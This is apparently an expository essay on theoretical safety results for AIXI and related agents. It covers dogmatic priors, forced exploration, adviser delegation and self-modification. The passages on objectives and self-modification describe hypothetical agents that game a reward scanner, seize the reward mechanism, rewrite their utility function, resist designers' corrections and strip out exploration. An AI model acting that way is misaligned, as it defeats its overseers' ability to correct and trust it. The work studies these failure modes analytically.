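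A weaker standard of success would not help. In his 2003 exposition, Hutter considers counting the steps at which AIXI's action differs from the best one for the history it has reached. He calls an environment asymptotically learnable if the share of such steps tends to zero, and claims without proof that AIXI can learn every relevant environment in this sense. Going to hell counts as a single wrong decision under this standard, which Hutter considers fair to an agent that had no way to know better. But the standard is wrong for anyone who has to live with the consequences, because it ignores how much harm a decision does.

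Dominance also applies directly to events. Let $A$ be a set of histories, for instance all those in which the smoke alarm sounds. The mixture's probability for $A$ under a policy $\pi$ is again a weighted sum, so

$$\mu^\pi(A) \;\le\; \frac{\xi^\pi(A)}{w_\mu}$$

where $\mu^\pi$ and $\xi^\pi$ are the probabilities when $\pi$ chooses the actions. This is a genuine safety theorem, and it holds even where there are traps, but it is very demanding. To keep the true probability of the alarm below 1 per cent when $w_\mu = 2^{-100}$, a designer would need a policy to which the mixture gives an alarm probability below about $8 \times 10^{-33}$. Nothing in AIXI's decision rule makes it look for such a policy.

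## The view that the prior decides how the agent behaves

The agent that never opens door B gives a weight of 0.6 to a false hypothesis about it, and nothing that happens at door A can change that weight, so the prior determines what this agent does for the rest of its existence. Laurent Orseau, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that AIXI can end up in the same position in far more general settings. Their results support the view that the learning theorems are correct but cover only the actions the agent tries, which the prior determines.

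### How a Bayesian agent stops exploring

Hutter once conjectured that AIXI would come close to the best achievable value, on average over time, in every computable environment. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI can fall short of optimal behaviour, and extended the proof to agents with an infinite horizon and to every prior fixed in advance. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, wrote that this refuted the conjecture. The key idea of the proof was that AIXI eventually stops exploring, which they found somewhat surprising because people normally assume that a Bayesian agent balances exploring and collecting rewards in a principled way.

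*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example small enough to calculate. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some step $i$ and 1 from then on, but the agent does not know $i$. The agent assigns a prior weight of one half to the hypothesis that action 1 never gives a reward, and spreads the other half over the possible values of $i$, with weight $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ for each. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

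At step 0, the hypothesis that action 1 already gives reward has a weight of 1/4. If the agent tries action 1 once and gets nothing, it can return to action 0 for good, which gives a value of 0.45. Trying action 1 therefore has an expected value of $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875$. Never trying it has a value of 0.5, so some exploration increases the expected value.

Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward. This rules out every value of $i$ up to 100, and the weight of the hypothesis that action 1 never gives reward rises to 102/103. Another try is worth at most $\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103}$, or about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again. If action 1 starts to give reward at step 1,000, the agent will collect half of the available reward for ever, even though its choices are optimal under its own beliefs.

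### A prior that enforces any policy

The agent in this example at least begins with reasonable beliefs, and it explores a little. Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed universal priors under which AIXI may never explore at all. Their main theorem concerns what they call the dogmatic prior. Let $\pi$ be any computable policy, $\xi$ any universal mixture and $\varepsilon$ any positive number. Then there is a universal mixture $\xi'$ such that, after every history $h$ that is consistent with $\pi$ and has $V^\pi_\xi(h) > \varepsilon$, the action $\pi(h)$ is the only optimal action for $\xi'$. (A history is consistent with $\pi$ if every action in it is the one that $\pi$ prescribes.)

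The proof adds one hypothesis, $\nu$. As long as every action agrees with $\pi$, $\nu$ gives each percept the same probability as $\xi$ does. After the first departure, it predicts a reward of 0 at every step for ever. Leike and Hutter then mix the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Every environment that had a positive weight in $\xi$ still has one in $\xi'$, multiplied by $\varepsilon/2$, so $\xi'$ is also a universal mixture. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their shares of belief constant, at $\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$ for $\nu$ and $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$ for $\xi$. Write $\alpha$ for the action that $\pi$ prescribes and $\beta$ for any other action. Continuing with $\pi$ has the same value under $\nu$ and $\xi$. A departure is worth nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under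 $\xi$. Hence

$$V^*_{\xi'}(h\alpha) \;\ge\; V^\pi_\xi(h) \;>\; \varepsilon \;>\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \;\ge\; V^*_{\xi'}(h\beta)$$

and the agent does what $\pi$ prescribes.

Suppose a delivery robot chooses at each step between a long corridor with reward 0.1 and a short one with reward 1. Let $\pi$ be the policy of always taking the long corridor, and let $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Assume that $\xi$ has already learned the long corridor's reward.

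| Part of the prior | Share of belief | Value of the long corridor | Value of the short corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu$ (punishes any departure) | 0.952 | 0.1 | 0 |
| $\xi$ (the ordinary mixture) | 0.048 | 0.1 | at most 1 |
| $\xi'$ (weighted average) | 1 | 0.1 | at most 0.048 |

The robot still takes the long corridor at step ten million, and it predicts every reward correctly. A single trip through the short corridor would correct its belief. Since $\nu$ assigns probability zero to a reward of 1 there, Bayes' rule would cut the weight of $\nu$ to zero. But the robot never makes that trip because it expects to lose all future reward if it does. It would consider leaving only if the long corridor's reward fell below about 0.048, because it would then have little reward to lose.

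Leike and Hutter apply the theorem to a task in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. Only an agent that looks no further than the next reward is immune, because a threat about later rewards has no effect on it. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy, computable or not, some universal mixture makes AIXI follow that policy for its whole lifetime.

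A different construction, the indifference prior, makes an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps value all actions equally. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The machine treats the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask and reverses the agent's action wherever the mask contains a 1. All masks have the same weight, so the agent's actions don't affect the mixture's predictions. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

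### Why the same change hardly affects prediction

In the corridor example, the true environment has at least 0.025 times the weight in $\xi'$ that it has in $\xi$. The limit on total prediction error is $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, so the dogmatic prior raises that limit by at most $\ln 40$, or about 3.7 nats. That increase covers all the predictor's errors over an infinite future, whereas the robot loses 0.9 at every step.

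Any universal machine can run any other's programs through a compiler, a translating program of fixed length. Changing the machine therefore lengthens the shortest program for any environment by at most the compiler's length, and the bound on prediction errors grows by a constant. This invariance is why people usually don't worry about the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter show that there can be no such invariance theorem for AIXI. A false belief loses weight only when it wrongly predicts a percept that arrives, so a false belief about an untried action, like the one about door B, keeps all its weight.

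### The collapse of Pareto optimality

AIXI's Pareto optimality does not constrain its behaviour, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction.

Suppose that some policy $\tilde\pi$ did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history that both can reach. We can build an environment that reproduces the percepts in that history exactly, then gives reward 1 for ever if the agent takes the action $\pi$ prescribes and reward 0 for ever otherwise. In this environment $\tilde\pi$ does worse than $\pi$, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action.

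If the two policies first differ at step 11 and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it, $\tilde\pi$ loses $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent, of the whole range of values. Doing nothing forever and taking the long corridor forever are both Pareto optimal by this argument.

### Intelligence scores and the choice of machine

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure intelligence by the weighted average that AIXI maximises:

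$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi$$

$\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is a policy's score, with values counted from the first step. AIXI has the highest possible score, but only if the measure uses the same universal machine as the agent.

Leike and Hutter first keep the measure fixed and change the agent. A computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, because it can copy the worst policy's first few thousand actions from a table and discounting makes later actions negligible. With a prior that is dogmatic about this policy, AIXI scores almost as badly.

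They also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure used to score it. Consider an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever. If the measure gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every policy that begins differently scores at least 0.999. A similar argument shows that, for any chosen margin, some universal machine gives the policy "do nothing" a score within that margin of the maximum. They conclude that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain".

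### Choosing a natural machine

Arguing precisely that the machine behind a dogmatic prior is contrived, and that no sensible designer would use it, requires a definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to provide one in 2010. He considered the probability that one universal machine simulates another, given the lengths of their compilers, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but found that none exists.

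Leike and Hutter discuss a simpler test, which fixes a reference machine and accepts another machine only if each can run the other's programs with a short compiler. Running the reference machine's programs on the indifference prior's machine takes a compiler of $m$ bits, so the test excludes that machine when the agent's lifetime is long. Dogmatic priors are harder to exclude. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the compiler is 5 bits long in one direction, and in the other its length depends mainly on the length of the shortest program for $\pi$. The test therefore excludes dogmas about complicated policies, but not about policies with very short programs, such as "always take the long corridor". Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the test also leaves open how to choose the reference machine.

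### Forcing an initial learning phase

A designer could instead make the agent explore for the first $n$ steps, whatever it believes, and maximise expected reward only after that. A single forced trip down the short corridor would correct the delivery robot's behaviour.

A learning phase of $n$ steps defeats the prior in the example, but the proof adapts to any $n$ that the designer announces in advance. Let $\nu$ agree with $\xi$ for the first $n$ steps whatever the agent does, and punish departures from $\pi$ only after that. The learning phase then yields no evidence against $\nu$, and the rest of the proof works with the same numbers. A learning phase can also fail under a mild prior. If action 1 in the earlier example starts to give reward at step 1,000, a learning phase that ends at step 999 only strengthens the agent's belief that action 1 is worthless.

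The difficulty disappears in ergodic Markov decision processes if the agent plans further ahead over time, because Hutter's convergence result for these processes holds for every prior over that class. A designer who can rule out all other environments therefore doesn't need a special universal machine or a learning phase.

### Adding exploration for the agent's whole life

Leike and Hutter argue that an agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards before it knows much, so it relies on its prior and never gets the experience that would correct it. They suggest adding an exploration component. Several agents with such a component converge to good behaviour whichever universal machine defines the prior, even if that prior is dogmatic.

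Lattimore and Hutter distinguish two standards of success, strong and weak asymptotic optimality. Strong asymptotic optimality, which Aslanides uses, requires the gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value to shrink to zero. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero, so the agent can make infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

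Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy meets the strong standard over all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable. Suppose that "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives nothing. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop playing long stretches of "down", because each one loses too much reward. But in another environment, identical up to that point, one more long stretch of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for ever. The policy never plays that stretch, so it stays at least a quarter below the best value. They also show that no computable deterministic policy meets even the weak standard, because a computable environment can compute the policy's next action and reward only the opposite one. With a discount of $1/(k(k+1))$ at step $k$, under which the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, not even an incomputable deterministic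 policy meets the weak standard.

A randomised policy can avoid the first of these results. The proof requires a time after which the policy is certain never to complete another long stretch of "down", and a randomised policy may not have one.

Thompson sampling, the oldest of the randomised methods, comes from the study of slot machines with unknown odds. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. The true environment's weight does not go to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns what the best policy leads to. If a false hypothesis predicts a higher reward, the agent eventually draws it, tests the prediction and refutes it. In the corridor example, about one draw in 21 comes from the ordinary mixture $\xi$. As soon as one of these draws makes the short corridor the better choice, the robot goes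 there, receives a reward of 1 and abandons the dogma. Leike proved that the value of Thompson sampling converges to that of the best policy in stochastic environments. If the environment also allows recovery from every mistake, the agent's regret grows more slowly than time.

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore and Hutter designed and Leike revised, explores in bursts. During a burst it ignores reward and seeks information by following the policy that it expects to change its beliefs most. A burst begins whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. If the prior has finite entropy, the total information to gain is finite, so the bursts become rarer. Inq seeks information in the same way, but it decides at random whether to explore, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from bursts of various lengths.

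Optimistic agents act as if the most favourable hypothesis they have not yet rejected were true. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a simpler strategy whose guarantee covers a restricted set of environments. An even simpler strategy, acting at random with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, can fail because some features of an environment may appear too rarely for such an agent to learn them.

Kim and Lee introduced AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction) in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (February 2026). This agent has no hypotheses about its environment and does no planning. Its mixture contains predictors of its own return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow an action. At each step it takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a fixed probability $\tau$ it acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that the gap between its value and the best achievable value eventually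 stays within any margin $\varepsilon$ that the designer chooses. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem requires a $\tau$ of at most 0.001, which means the agent never stops acting at random but does so on average no more than once in a thousand steps.

AIQI's guarantee assumes that the mixture contains a correct predictor of the returns that AIQI's own policy will produce. That policy depends on the mixture, so the assumption is circular unless the designer chooses the class of predictors carefully. Kim and Lee obtain a suitable class from a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. Unlike AIXI, if AIQI learns from a history that another policy produced, it may come to predict that policy's returns and choose the wrong actions.

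| Agent | How it explores | What it attains | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Acts on a hypothesis drawn from the posterior | Weak asymptotic optimality | The true environment has positive prior weight |
| BayesExp | Seeks information when the expected gain exceeds a falling threshold | Weak asymptotic optimality | Prior of finite entropy |
| Inq | Seeks information with a probability that depends on the expected gain | Strong asymptotic optimality | Geometric or similar discounting |
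| Optimistic agents | Act on the most favourable hypothesis not yet rejected | Weak asymptotic optimality | A restricted set of environments |
| AIQI | Acts at random with a fixed probability | Strong asymptotic optimality up to a margin $\varepsilon$ | A correct predictor of its own returns in the mixture |

### Why such an agent must try everything

All these guarantees compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, so they allow it to fall into a trap. Cohen and colleagues prove the stronger result that, under one assumption about the environment, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability one either cause any given event, including its own destruction, or lose the ability to cause it.

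They assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. From this they derive a lemma, "Try Everything". For any computable deterministic policy, any number of steps $m$ and any recognisable type of situation that recurs without end, the agent will, with probability one, follow that policy for $m$ steps from that type of situation infinitely often.

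Suppose a strongly optimal warehouse robot drives down a wet ramp at full speed exactly three times. Another environment could match the real one until the fourth such drive and then give the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, so it belongs to the class, and it would have produced the same history. In it, each time the robot returns to the ramp, it could reach a value of 1 within a few steps by driving down at full speed, but it doesn't. The gap between its value and the best achievable value therefore never shrinks to zero, which contradicts strong optimality. So the robot must drive down the ramp at full speed a fourth time and, by the same reasoning, a fifth, and so on.

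If each drive has a 1 per cent chance of wrecking the robot, the chance of surviving 1,000 drives is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004 per cent. The robot can avoid being wrecked only if that event becomes inaccessible. The paper defines an event as inaccessible when the robot never again has an endless supply of recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world would normally be able to destroy itself if it tried.

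A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents, but it requires the opportunities to come up in a positive fraction of all steps. According to the paper, every asymptotically optimal agent then known, including Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, tries everything even if the environment does contain a heaven. The random choices of AIQI, a later design, have the same effect. With two actions and $\tau = 0.001$, AIQI takes each action with a probability of at least 1 in 2,000 at every step, however bad it predicts the result to be. If one of the actions is always fatal, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

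The theorem covers every event that someone could in principle specify as a set of histories, so it doesn't require a definition of destruction. It holds regardless of which hypotheses gain weight and which universal machine is used. The guarantee therefore follows from the agent's specification, but no designer wants the behaviour it guarantees.

Cohen and colleagues consider AIXI's reluctance to explore reasonable, since AIXI may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. In an online discussion of their paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why designers should not settle for the Bayesian agent. The reply was that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost every policy is optimal for some universal prior. A dogmatic prior would keep the agent safe if it favoured a cautious policy and destroy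 it if it favoured a reckless one. The paper instead proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor.

### Avoiding traps with an adviser

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proves a regret bound for environments with traps by adding a source of information other than the prior and the agent's own experiments. Kosoy starts from a pair of environments much like Hutter's heaven and hell, where no algorithm can do well in both without help. A person often knows which action is dangerous, but human knowledge is hard to write down formally, so Kosoy lets the agent delegate single decisions to an adviser and observe what the adviser does.

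The setting is much narrower than AIXI's. The agent has a finite number $N$ of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. Every environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows the reward for each state. The true environment and adviser are among the hypotheses. The adviser must also be "sane", which means that in every state it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and it takes an action that is best in the long term with probability greater than some fixed number $q$.

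The agent starts with equal belief in all hypotheses. At regular intervals it draws one at random, as in Thompson sampling, and works out the best action under that hypothesis. Before acting, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take this action here. If one does, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent delegates the decision to the adviser. The agent drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$ (eta), because otherwise even very improbable ones would make it delegate for ever.

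This procedure can correct a dogma without a reckless experiment. Suppose the delivery robot has two hypotheses, each with a probability of one half. Under the first, the short corridor is the best choice and the adviser takes it one time in ten. Under the second, the short corridor is a trap and the adviser never takes it. Whenever the robot draws the first hypothesis, it would choose the short corridor, but it delegates because the second hypothesis predicts a trap there. If the first hypothesis is true, the adviser will take the short corridor after about ten delegations on average, which reduces the probability of the second hypothesis to zero. With $\eta = 0.001$, the robot would wrongly give up the first hypothesis only after 66 delegations in a row without a trip through the short corridor, which has a probability of about 0.1 per cent. If the short corridor is a trap, neither the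 adviser nor the robot ever enters it, and after 66 delegations the robot gives up the first hypothesis and stops delegating.

The agent cannot keep delegating indefinitely, because each delegation gives it information. Kosoy shows that the expected information from a delegation is at least proportional to $\eta q$. The agent starts with $\ln N$ nats of uncertainty, so the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of $\ln N/(\eta q)$. The agent can still enter a trap if it discards the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most $\eta(N-1)$, averaged over the hypotheses. With ten hypotheses and $\eta = 0.001$, this bound is 0.9 per cent.

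With suitable settings, and for a discount factor $\gamma$ close enough to one, the regret in each of the $N$ environments satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg} \;\le\; c\,\Big(N^6 \ln N \,\big(\tfrac{1}{q} + |\mathcal{A}|\big)(\bar t + 1)\Big)^{1/4} (1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\bar t$ measures how bad a recoverable mistake can be. Kosoy scales regret to lie between 0 and 1 and counts it from the first step, so falling into a trap causes high regret. If a trap always adds at least 0.5 to the regret, a regret of 0.01 implies that the agent enters one with a probability of at most 2 per cent. The value theorems for AIXI could not provide this kind of bound in environments with permanent harm.

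The agent's horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to it, is $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the horizon grows by a factor of 10,000, the bound on regret falls to a tenth of its previous value, and the number of delegations increases about tenfold. The bound rises steeply with the number of hypotheses, $N$. With every other factor set to one, ten hypotheses require a horizon of $10^{10}$ steps before the bound falls to 0.1, and a thousand hypotheses require $10^{22}$. For an infinite class such as AIXI's, the bound gives no guarantee. Kosoy notes that the analysis is limited to finite classes and that the designer must adjust the settings to the horizon in advance. Cohen and colleagues add that the approach cannot be used in the general environments they study, which do not have finitely many states.

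The theorem also depends heavily on the adviser's sanity, although it does not require trust in whichever hypothesis leads at a given moment. The adviser must be sane in every state that the agent might reach, including unfamiliar ones, and a person who has never seen a situation may not know which actions are fatal in it.

### Whether a guarantee for one machine rests on the specification

The designer specifies the universal machine, so a theorem that holds for one machine and fails for others is still a theorem about a specification. The dogmatic prior is an example. If the designer trusts a computable policy $\pi$ and builds the dogmatic prior $\xi'$ around it, AIXI with that prior will do what $\pi$ prescribes in every environment, for as long as $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ stays above $\varepsilon$.

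This guarantee has little practical use, because the designer could run $\pi$ directly and get the same behaviour without AIXI. The condition on $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ also depends on which hypotheses in the ordinary mixture have gained weight after the history $h$. If those hypotheses predict that $\pi$ will earn almost nothing, the agent can abandon $\pi$, and the theorem does not constrain what it does next.

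A designer wants a machine for which AIXI explores what is worth exploring and leaves the rest alone. In 2015, Leike and Hutter could not name one. To prove that a given machine qualifies, someone would have to bound the combined weight of all programs that fit the data but falsely predict disaster after an untried action, and show that programs with correct warnings have enough weight. Both tasks require knowing what the heavily weighted programs predict about untried actions. The choice of machine sets each hypothesis's initial weight, so a guarantee that holds only for some machines rests on the specification but still depends on the content of the hypotheses. The designer has to examine that content before the agent starts, without data to narrow it down.

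## The view that the objective predicts failure more firmly than safety

A designer specifies the agent's objective as well as its prior, and the objective includes how the agent values its own future. Cole Wyeth, who studies AIXI at the University of Waterloo, thinks abstract models can show why a safety plan will fail more readily than they can show that one will succeed. Wyeth argues in the essay *Modeling versus Implementation* that predicting success also requires knowing that the model stays accurate through vast increases in intelligence.

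### Why one counterexample is enough

AIXI suits this purpose because it is defined at the limit of intelligence. It is uncertain about its environment but has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth considers a roughly appropriate model of an agent much smarter than anything it has to deal with. It also plans explicitly for reward, whereas a standard reinforcement learning system trains on a reward signal and then carries out the behaviour it learned. Wyeth concludes that a very intelligent agent pursuing a reward signal will probably seize control of the reward mechanism.

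A safety plan has to work in every situation the agent may meet, so one counterexample refutes it. Suppose the warehouse robot earns a reward whenever a scanner registers a parcel. A designer can reject this plan after noticing that the robot could scan one parcel a thousand times, but to approve it would have to rule out every such trick, including those nobody has thought of. Wyeth adds that superintelligent agents optimise so hard that giving them an almost correct objective is not good enough.

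A reader commenting on the essay describes a scale from proofs about a system's exact code to idealised models such as AIXI, which bear little resemblance to the system. For safety, this reader wants to be as close to the code as possible, but accepts that the idealised models can demonstrate threats.

The prediction about the scanner still assumes that the robot learns it can scan a parcel twice. This is an assumption about the robot's hypotheses, and such assumptions matter more for some kinds of failure than for others.

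### Three ways to value a future self

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) ask whether a rational agent that could change itself, such as a robot whose arms can reach its own computer, would want to. They start from Omohundro's (2008) argument that any sufficiently intelligent system tries to preserve its goals, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them.

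In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the utility function $u_{t+1}$ that the agent will use from the next step on. In a parallel version, the agent selects its next policy directly. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor $\gamma$. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers by letting it make almost any change to itself at any time.

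Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. Whether it submits the command depends on how it values the future:

$$\begin{aligned} Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\,\big] \\ Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{t} + \gamma V^{\pi}\,\big] \\ Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{t} + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\,\big] \end{aligned}$$

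$Q$ is the value of an action, and $V$ is the value of everything after it, calculated the same way. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function and assumes that its current policy $\pi$ will keep choosing its actions, even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but recognises that the changed policy $\pi_{t+1}$ will choose its actions.

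Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the original utility function assigns good play 0.6 per step. An agent with a constant utility function has no reason to play well, so suppose the original function assigns its play 0.1 per step.

| Way of valuing the future | Keep the goal | Set utility to 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps its goal |

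The realistic agent gets 1.5 by adding 0.6 for one more good move and $0.9 \times 1$ for careless play forever after that.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each row. For a hedonistic agent, always choosing the constant function is optimal because it gives the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the worst case, the agent then acts only to survive and keep receiving its deluded rewards, and may be hard to stop. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent, so it may damage itself by accident. AIXI is an ignorant agent because it plans as though nothing in the environment could overwrite its policy.

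Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent will adopt only policies whose actions are as good, by its original utility function, as those of its initial policy. The proof is by induction. An agent that acts optimally now compares possible successors by the original function. A successor that would act worse after even one possible percept has a lower expected value, so the agent doesn't choose it. The result covers only histories that the agent's own actions produce. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, whereas this result covers all optimal policies, however they break ties.

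The failure theorem makes weaker assumptions than the safety theorem. The hedonistic agent's constant utility function returns 1 after every percept, so changing its goal is optimal whatever it believes about chess. The safety theorem, which covers realistic agents, assumes the agent believes that percepts don't depend on its modifications. AIXI's class contains many hypotheses that violate this condition. One might be that the opponent will resign every game as soon as the agent has changed its utility function. Under that hypothesis, the change is worth 9.6 by the original function. A realistic agent with the numbers above will change its goal if the hypothesis has more than about 56 per cent of the weight, and if the hypothesis is false, the agent will play carelessly from then on.

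A designer could admit only hypotheses that ignore modifications, which would make the theorem depend on the specification alone. But changing the agent's program on a real computer can affect what the agent's sensors deliver, so the hypothesis class might then exclude the true environment. Both theorems also assume that the agent knows which actions modify it and how. Everitt and colleagues list learning about these effects as an open problem.

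An agent that preserves its goal can still be unsafe. A realistic agent will resist its designers if they want to correct a badly written utility function. If it is supposed to learn its utility function by replacing the current one over time, it will want to modify itself to stop learning. It will keep improving a utility function it knows is imperfect only if its initial function already values the improvement. A reader had hoped for such continued improvement in the discussion of Wyeth's essay. A realistic agent may also remove the exploration component that would help it overcome a dogmatic prior, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

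### Death as missing probability

AIXI's formula contains a value for death that no designer chose. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall in a semimeasure's probabilities as the probability that the agent dies:

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

Here $h$ is the history, $a$ is the next action, and the sum is over every possible percept $e$. If no percept arrives, the agent can't act again, because its policy needs a history that ends in a percept.

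They compare this with a more familiar model of death, in which the agent enters a state it can never leave and receives the same percept for ever. If the reward in that state is 0, each policy has the same value in one model as in the other. An agent whose hypotheses have missing probability therefore behaves as if death paid a reward of 0, although its definition doesn't specify this reward.

Suppose one action brings a reward of 0.5 forever and another kills the agent at once. Their values are 0.5 and 0, so the agent stays alive. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, moving the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], staying alive is worth −0.5 and death is still worth 0, so the agent chooses death. If the model instead included death as a state with its own reward, the subtraction would lower that reward too, and the agent would still prefer to live.

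Martin and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs for an agent that knows the true environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it immediately, but if all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one exists.

AIXI has to estimate the risk, and its estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose each trip down a ramp has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the warehouse robot. The true hypothesis represents this risk by assigning probabilities that add up to only 0.99 on each trip. Its normalised version rescales them to add up to one, and therefore predicts no deaths. Each trip the robot survives multiplies the weight of the true hypothesis, relative to the normalised one, by 0.99, so after 1,000 trips that relative weight has fallen by a factor of about 23,000. The only evidence that could favour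 the true hypothesis is the robot's destruction, after which it can no longer learn.

Martin and colleagues prove that while AIXI survives, its estimate of the probability of death on the path it follows tends to zero, however dangerous that path is. Its estimate for an untried action need not change. They conclude that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it cannot die. For example, an agent that always stays away from a cliff can go on believing that the cliff is deadly.

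The zero point of the reward thus determines whether missing probability attracts or repels AIXI. This part of the result follows from the specification, but which actions appear deadly depends on which programs stop after them and how much weight those programs have. This limits a tentative proposal by Martin and colleagues to give an agent negative rewards, so that it destroys itself once it is competent enough, instead of improving itself without limit. The agent would have to associate some available action with missing probability, and each failed attempt would make that action seem less deadly. Martin and colleagues also warn that a suicidal agent is dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

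### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program that stops printing may have no further prediction. On this reading, a semimeasure represents a set of probability assignments, called a credal set. The set contains every assignment that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does, and its members differ in how they distribute the missing probability.

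To value a policy without choosing among them, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral. For a total discounted reward $f$ that is never negative, it is

$$\oint f \, d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(f \ge b)\, db$$

The objective adds up, over all levels $b$, the semimeasure's lower bound on the probability that the total reward reaches $b$. This sum equals the lowest expected reward under any member of the credal set, so an agent that maximises it maximises its worst-case expected reward over that set.

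If rewards are never negative and 0 is among the possible rewards, the Choquet integral equals AIXI's ordinary value, because the worst possible continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which is also the value of death. With other reward ranges, the two readings can lead to different actions. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$. The table shows the value of always taking each action, first with these rewards and then after the designer subtracts 0.6 or 3 from both.

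| Rewards (safe, risky) | Safe action | Risky action, if the interaction ends in death | Risky action, if the rest is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 and 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −0.33 | −1.67 |

An agent that treats missing probability as death takes the safe action in the first row and the risky one in the other two. It switches as soon as the designer subtracts more than 0.5, while both rewards are still positive. An agent that treats missing probability as unknown assumes it will receive the smaller of the two rewards from then on. It prefers the risky action in every row, because subtracting a constant lowers all its values equally.

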